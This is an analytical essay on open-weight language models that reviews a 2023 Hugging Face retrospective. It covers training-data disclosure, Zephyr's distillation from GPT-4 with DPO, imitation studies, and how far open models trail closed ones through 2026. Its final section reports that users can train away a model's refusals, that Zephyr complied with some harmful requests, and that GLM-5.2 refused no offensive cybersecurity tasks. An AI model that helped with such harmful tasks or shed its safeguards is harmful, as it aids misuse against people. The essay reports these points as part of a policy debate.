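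Fourrier's example shows how little a model's name reveals. She suggests that a model called "llama2-zephyr-orca-ultra" is probably a merge of Llama 2 and Zephyr, fine-tuned on two datasets. But Zephyr is based on Mistral 7B, which uses grouped-query attention, while the Llama 2 models of similar size do not. Some of their weight matrices therefore have different shapes, which rules out simply averaging them. The model is more likely to be Llama 2 fine-tuned with Zephyr's data or method.

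Losing a model's history also creates a licensing problem. Anyone who passes on a model derived from Llama 2 must include Meta's licence, and recipients cannot comply with terms they do not know apply. Merged models have become a small share of downloads, but Longpre and colleagues found that 7% of downloads were of models that developers had adapted at least twice.

### Disclosure since 2023, measured by downloads

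The same study provides the best available measurement of the trend Fourrier described. Its download records cover 851,000 models, but developers' disclosures had to be checked by hand. Longpre and colleagues had trained annotators do this for 2,875 models, covering every model that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in any week from June 2020 to August 2025. These models account for 49.6% of all downloads. The results are shares of downloads, so one popular model can count for more than thousands of obscure ones.

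| Training data | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and publicly available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| Remainder | 8.8% | 16.9% | 12.7% | 14.2% |

The remainder is probably partial disclosure, the study's category for models whose developers describe their data only in general terms, such as "web data". Llama 2 would belong there. In their discussion, Longpre and colleagues describe the fall from 79.3% as a decline in models disclosing "any information" about their data, but that figure includes only models whose main datasets are also public.

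The decline is large, but it is weak evidence about language models. Text generators made up only 11% of the study's downloads in 2023 and 20.3% in 2025. For an adapted model, the annotators considered only the data used in the adaptation. A version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on a public dataset therefore counts as disclosed, although Meta never released the original training data, and a quantized copy of a fully documented model counts as undisclosed if its maker mentions no additional data.

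That second case could explain part of the trend, because quantized models' share of downloads rose by 11 percentage points between 2023 and 2025. If the annotators marked all of these models as undisclosed, the models could account for more than half of the 20-point rise in the undisclosed category. The figures fit Fourrier's observation, but they do not show how much more secretive the developers of base models became.

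Licences changed much less over the same period. Licences that allow open use covered 54.1% of downloads in 2023 and 55.1% in 2025, according to a table by Longpre and colleagues, who nevertheless describe a steep decline in such licences.

### New definitions, new rules and fully open models

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published a separate definition of open-source AI. It requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself, because developers cannot always share it legally, as with medical records. Some free-software advocates consider this too weak, arguing that nobody can fully study or rebuild a model without its data. Meta, by contrast, objected that no single definition could fit AI. The OSI replied that this dispute was beside the point because Llama's licence had already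 failed the older software definition.

Free licences are now common among the leading open models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most used have a licence the Initiative approves. It adds that these models do not necessarily meet the Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which also covers data and code. Many developers still describe their training data only in general terms. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), a study of outdated medical knowledge in language models, found that Meta described Llama 3.3's data as about 15 trillion tokens from public sources, and found no specifics for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model.

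The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation rules, but not from this one. The official template asks for the main public datasets and the most heavily used web domains. A completed summary would reveal far more about the training data than the Llama 2 paper did, but not enough to rebuild a model.

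A few developers go much further. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes projects that release their data, code, training logs and intermediate versions. Its example is OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. In 2024 the institute published Dolma, the full pretraining dataset for the first OLMo models, and in November 2025 it released the data for OLMo 3. Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre took a similar approach with Apertus, released in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, the same as the largest Llama 2.

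## Closed models in the post, and the size of the gap

Fourrier begins by noting that the debate over open and closed models had reached a wide audience, but she never measures the gap between them. She compares open models mainly with GPT-3, from 2020. She writes that GLM-130B and Meta's OPT performed about as well as GPT-3, and that LLaMA-13B beat it on most benchmarks. She also calls the largest LLaMA "state of the art when it came out". That can only be true of open models, because the largest LLaMA scored about 64% on MMLU, while GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, scored 70%.

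Fourrier supposes, without giving evidence, that closed labs probably knew DeepMind's result about training data before DeepMind published it. This was true of DeepMind itself, which kept Chinchilla closed. OpenAI probably didn't know the result in 2020, when it trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

GPT-4 appears in the post only as a source of training material. Microsoft used it to write instructions for fine-tuning, the Camel-AI project used it to write examples in physics, biology and chemistry, and the Chinese non-profit OpenBMB used it to compare answers for a dataset called UltraFeedback. Vicuna was trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Databricks' Dolly dataset was an exception, with 15,000 instructions written by people. Fourrier credits the year's progress partly to datasets made with "high-quality pretrained LLMs", but doesn't mention that the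 strongest of these were closed.

### How Zephyr learned from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Hugging Face's own chat model, Zephyr, depended on closed models at every stage after pretraining. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, a paper with Fourrier among its 14 authors, started from Mistral 7B and adapted it in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned it on example requests and answers, which is called instruction tuning. The examples came from UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues that GPT-3.5 had generated.
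2. They took pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4 had scored every answer for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, the team kept the answer with the highest score and picked one of the other three at random.
3. They trained the model to favour the better answer in each pair, using direct preference optimization (DPO).

The first step also passed on bad habits. After training on all of UltraChat, the model got capital letters wrong and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitals, filtered out the unwanted answers and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

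Meta had used human rankings to train the chat versions of Llama 2. The Zephyr team collected none, because GPT-4 had already done the rating. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, DPO maximises

log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is the same probability before this step began, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and σ gives 0.5, which means no preference. The value rises as the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was at the start and the rejected one becomes less likely.

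The constant β, which the team set to 0.1, controls how far the model moves. For σ to reach 0.9, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's has to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. This takes only a small change per token, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both answers have 100 tokens, it is enough to make each token of the preferred answer about 12% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 10% less likely.

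A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs, or at most 64 GPU-hours, while pretraining the smallest Llama 2 took about 184,000. This comparison leaves out the compute used to build GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Tunstall and colleagues also tested which steps mattered, using MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions on which GPT-4 marks each answer from 1 to 10. Instruction tuning alone gave 6.64, and adding one pass of DPO raised the score to 7.00. When the team replaced DPO with more fine-tuning on only the best answers from UltraFeedback, the score fell to 6.19, so DPO's gain seems to have come from the contrast between better and worse answers. DPO without instruction tuning gave 4.76, because the model hadn't learned the format of a conversation.

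The final version had three passes of DPO. The table also gives AlpacaEval scores, which are the share of 805 questions where GPT-4 picked the model's answer over one from an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Source of preferences | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | GPT-4 | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | People | 6.86 | 92.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | People | 7.94 | 89.4% |
| Claude 2 | People | 8.06 | 91.4% |
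| GPT-4 | People | 8.99 | 95.3% |

Zephyr beat Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size, on one of the two tests, but Tunstall and colleagues report that it was much worse than the closed models at mathematics and coding. They also warn that GPT-4 is a biased judge, which favours long answers and models trained on its own output. GPT-4 rated Zephyr's training data and also marked both tests, so part of Zephyr's lead over Llama 2 Chat may reflect this bias rather than better answers. On MMLU, which doesn't use a model as a judge, Zephyr scored 61.4% and Llama 2 Chat 69.8%.

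### What imitation did not transfer

Five months before Zephyr came out, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) asked in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* how much an open model can learn from a closed one. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers who didn't know which model had written each answer rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

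Benchmarks gave a very different picture. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, ChatGPT scored 31%, and training on its conversations made LLaMA worse:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| ChatGPT conversations on many subjects | 10% | 15% |
| About 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers in the style of the test | 22% | 27% |

Broad imitation of ChatGPT did not improve coding or MMLU performance either, but the models did learn its style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the best imitation model 81%, almost as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The imitation models also became less toxic because they had learned to decline some requests, as ChatGPT did.

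Fourrier describes distillation as "taking the knowledge from a high-performing model", which overstates what broad chat datasets of this size can transfer. Gudibande and colleagues pointed out that their imitation data was about a thousandth the size of the pretraining text, too little to add much knowledge. They concluded that open developers needed better base models, and suggested that feedback from the stronger model might work better than copying its answers.

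Zephyr had both a better base model and GPT-4's feedback, but it still fell short in mathematics and coding. This finding applies only to the methods and small datasets of 2023, and distillation on a larger scale might still transfer more.

### How far behind open models were in 2023

Mistral's own comparison was the most favourable to open models. Jiang and colleagues' table in the Mixtral paper leaves out GPT-4 and shows Mixtral scoring higher than GPT-3.5 on five of seven tests. Most of the margins were small, such as 70.6% against 70.0% on MMLU, but Mixtral led by 60.7% to 52.2% on a set of programming problems.

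In late December 2023, Jeff Boudier, Hugging Face's head of product and growth, told the technology site VentureBeat that human evaluations ranked Mixtral as the third most helpful model, behind GPT-4 and Claude. AIPressRoom's *2023 was a great year for open-source LLMs* reproduces the article. Boudier doesn't name the evaluation, but it was probably Chatbot Arena, which calculates Elo ratings from people's votes for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In the Arena ranking of 22 December, which Jiang and colleagues reprint, Mixtral was sixth, below three versions of GPT-4 and two of Claude but ahead of the newest Claude. It was third only if each company's versions count as one model.

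By the usual Elo formula, Mixtral's four-point lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo means it would win 50.6% of votes between the two, practically a tie. GPT-4 Turbo, 122 points above Mixtral, would win about 67% of votes against it.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap when they retested old models for *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They used four benchmarks covering school mathematics, programming, trivia and general knowledge, scaled the scores so that the best result of the period was 100, and averaged them. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 70B scored 39.9. By this measure, open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 until July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

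These accounts differ partly because they compare different models, and Mixtral was better than Llama 2, especially at mathematics and code. The choice of test matters as much. In Jiang and colleagues' table, Llama 2 70B scored 69.9% on MMLU, level with GPT-3.5. SemiAnalysis, however, used a harder version of MMLU and gave programming a quarter of the weight. Llama 2 solved only 29% of the problems in that programming test when Mistral ran it.

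The conditions of a test can also change a score. The Mixtral paper reports that Mixtral scored 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in one table and 58.4% in another. For the higher figure, Mistral had the model answer each problem eight times and scored the most common answer. Arena votes, by contrast, measure which answer people like, and Gudibande and colleagues had found that a confident style could lead people to favor an answer even when its facts were wrong.

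No open model matches GPT-4 in any of these comparisons. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its 2026 data, the first version of GPT-4 scores 126.0, 01.AI's Yi-34B 117.4 and Llama 2 70B 113.1. Yi-34B came out almost eight months after GPT-4 and was still well behind it.

### How far behind they are now

Estimates for 2026 range from about three months to eight. Besides Epoch AI, they come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and from two government bodies. One is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The other is the UK's AI Security Institute, whose results appear in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

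| Source | Date in 2026 | Open model | Lag | What the tests cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May | The best on each day | 4 months on average | General ability |
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | General ability, partly on non-public tests |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | Cybersecurity |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Cybersecurity |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | General ability |

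For each day in the period it studied, Epoch AI takes the highest-scoring open model and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The open model can therefore count as level even if its score is somewhat lower. If it has to score higher, the average lag grows from four months to six. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. Under the stricter rule, Kimi was at least five months behind when it came out.

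Raschka uses another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

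The choice of benchmarks explains much of the spread. V4 Pro was about level with two-month-old closed models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but level with GPT-5, which was eight months old, on those CAISI chose. It scored 90% to Claude Opus 4.6's 91% on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, but 44% to 60% on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it did not choose them to make the Chinese model look weak.

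Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more to public ones. It adds that closed labs keep some of their strongest models unreleased. For both reasons, its four-month estimate of the gap is more likely to be too low than too high.

In cybersecurity, AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a four-month-old closed model on 70 short tasks and a nearly seven-month-old one in simulated networks that require long sequences of steps. For open models from early and mid-2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI warned that the newer result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump two closed models made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page listing its studies, gives a gap of 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. That is about twice Raschka's figure for general ability,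 though the dates, models and tests differ.

The sources disagree about whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's average gap for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, slightly shorter than its estimate for 2026. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open developers take half as long to catch up with each new generation of closed models. Open developers needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and then 4.8 and 6 months to match two closed models from late 2025 on tests of longer, more independent work, though the drop from 8.5 to 6 months is about 30% rather than half.

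SemiAnalysis measures how long open models take to match the closed model that began a period, while Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, including the days just after a new closed release. A model can also match another's score without being as useful. SemiAnalysis reports that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on its tests, but its staff still preferred Fable for daily work.

### The arguments for and against open release

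Fourrier's opening list of benefits includes a lower carbon footprint through reuse. Zephyr supports this point because its developers did not have to pretrain a model. The case for reproducible research is weaker when developers withhold their training data. AISI adds two practical advantages: users can run an open model on their own machines without sending data to its developer, and the developer cannot change or withdraw a copy users already have. Boudier similarly told VentureBeat that companies would want to keep AI in-house to protect customer data.

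Fourrier does not mention the main objection, which arises from the same lack of control. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block users and improve its safeguards. AISI notes that the developer permanently loses those options once the weights are public, and that users can often train away a model's refusals. Fourrier praises Llama 2's "strong focus on safety", but does not say that its users could undo that work.

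Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which ordinary fine-tuning did this without the user noticing. The Zephyr team trained their model only for helpfulness, left safety to future work, and published examples in which it complied with some harmful requests.

Supporters of open release reply that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what someone could already do with a search engine or a closed model. This was a strong argument in December 2023, when the best open models roughly matched GPT-3.5, which anyone could use through ChatGPT. It is weaker when a closed developer offers a dangerous ability only behind safeguards and an open model provides the same ability a few months later without them. AISI treats those months as time for defenders to prepare,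 so the size of the gap matters for safety as well as competition.

Evidence on the newest models is mixed. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or sensitive biology tasks in its test. CAISI found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but that it might resist manipulation better than other Chinese open models. Neither finding establishes the marginal risk, because a model may answer a dangerous question without giving more help than a library would.

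Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course in which developers release a model's weights only after tests show that they can manage its risks. They acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but think waiting for it would be a mistake. Their evidence for the benefits is also indirect, coming largely from studies of open-source software and open science. The proposal would need common standards, because one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.
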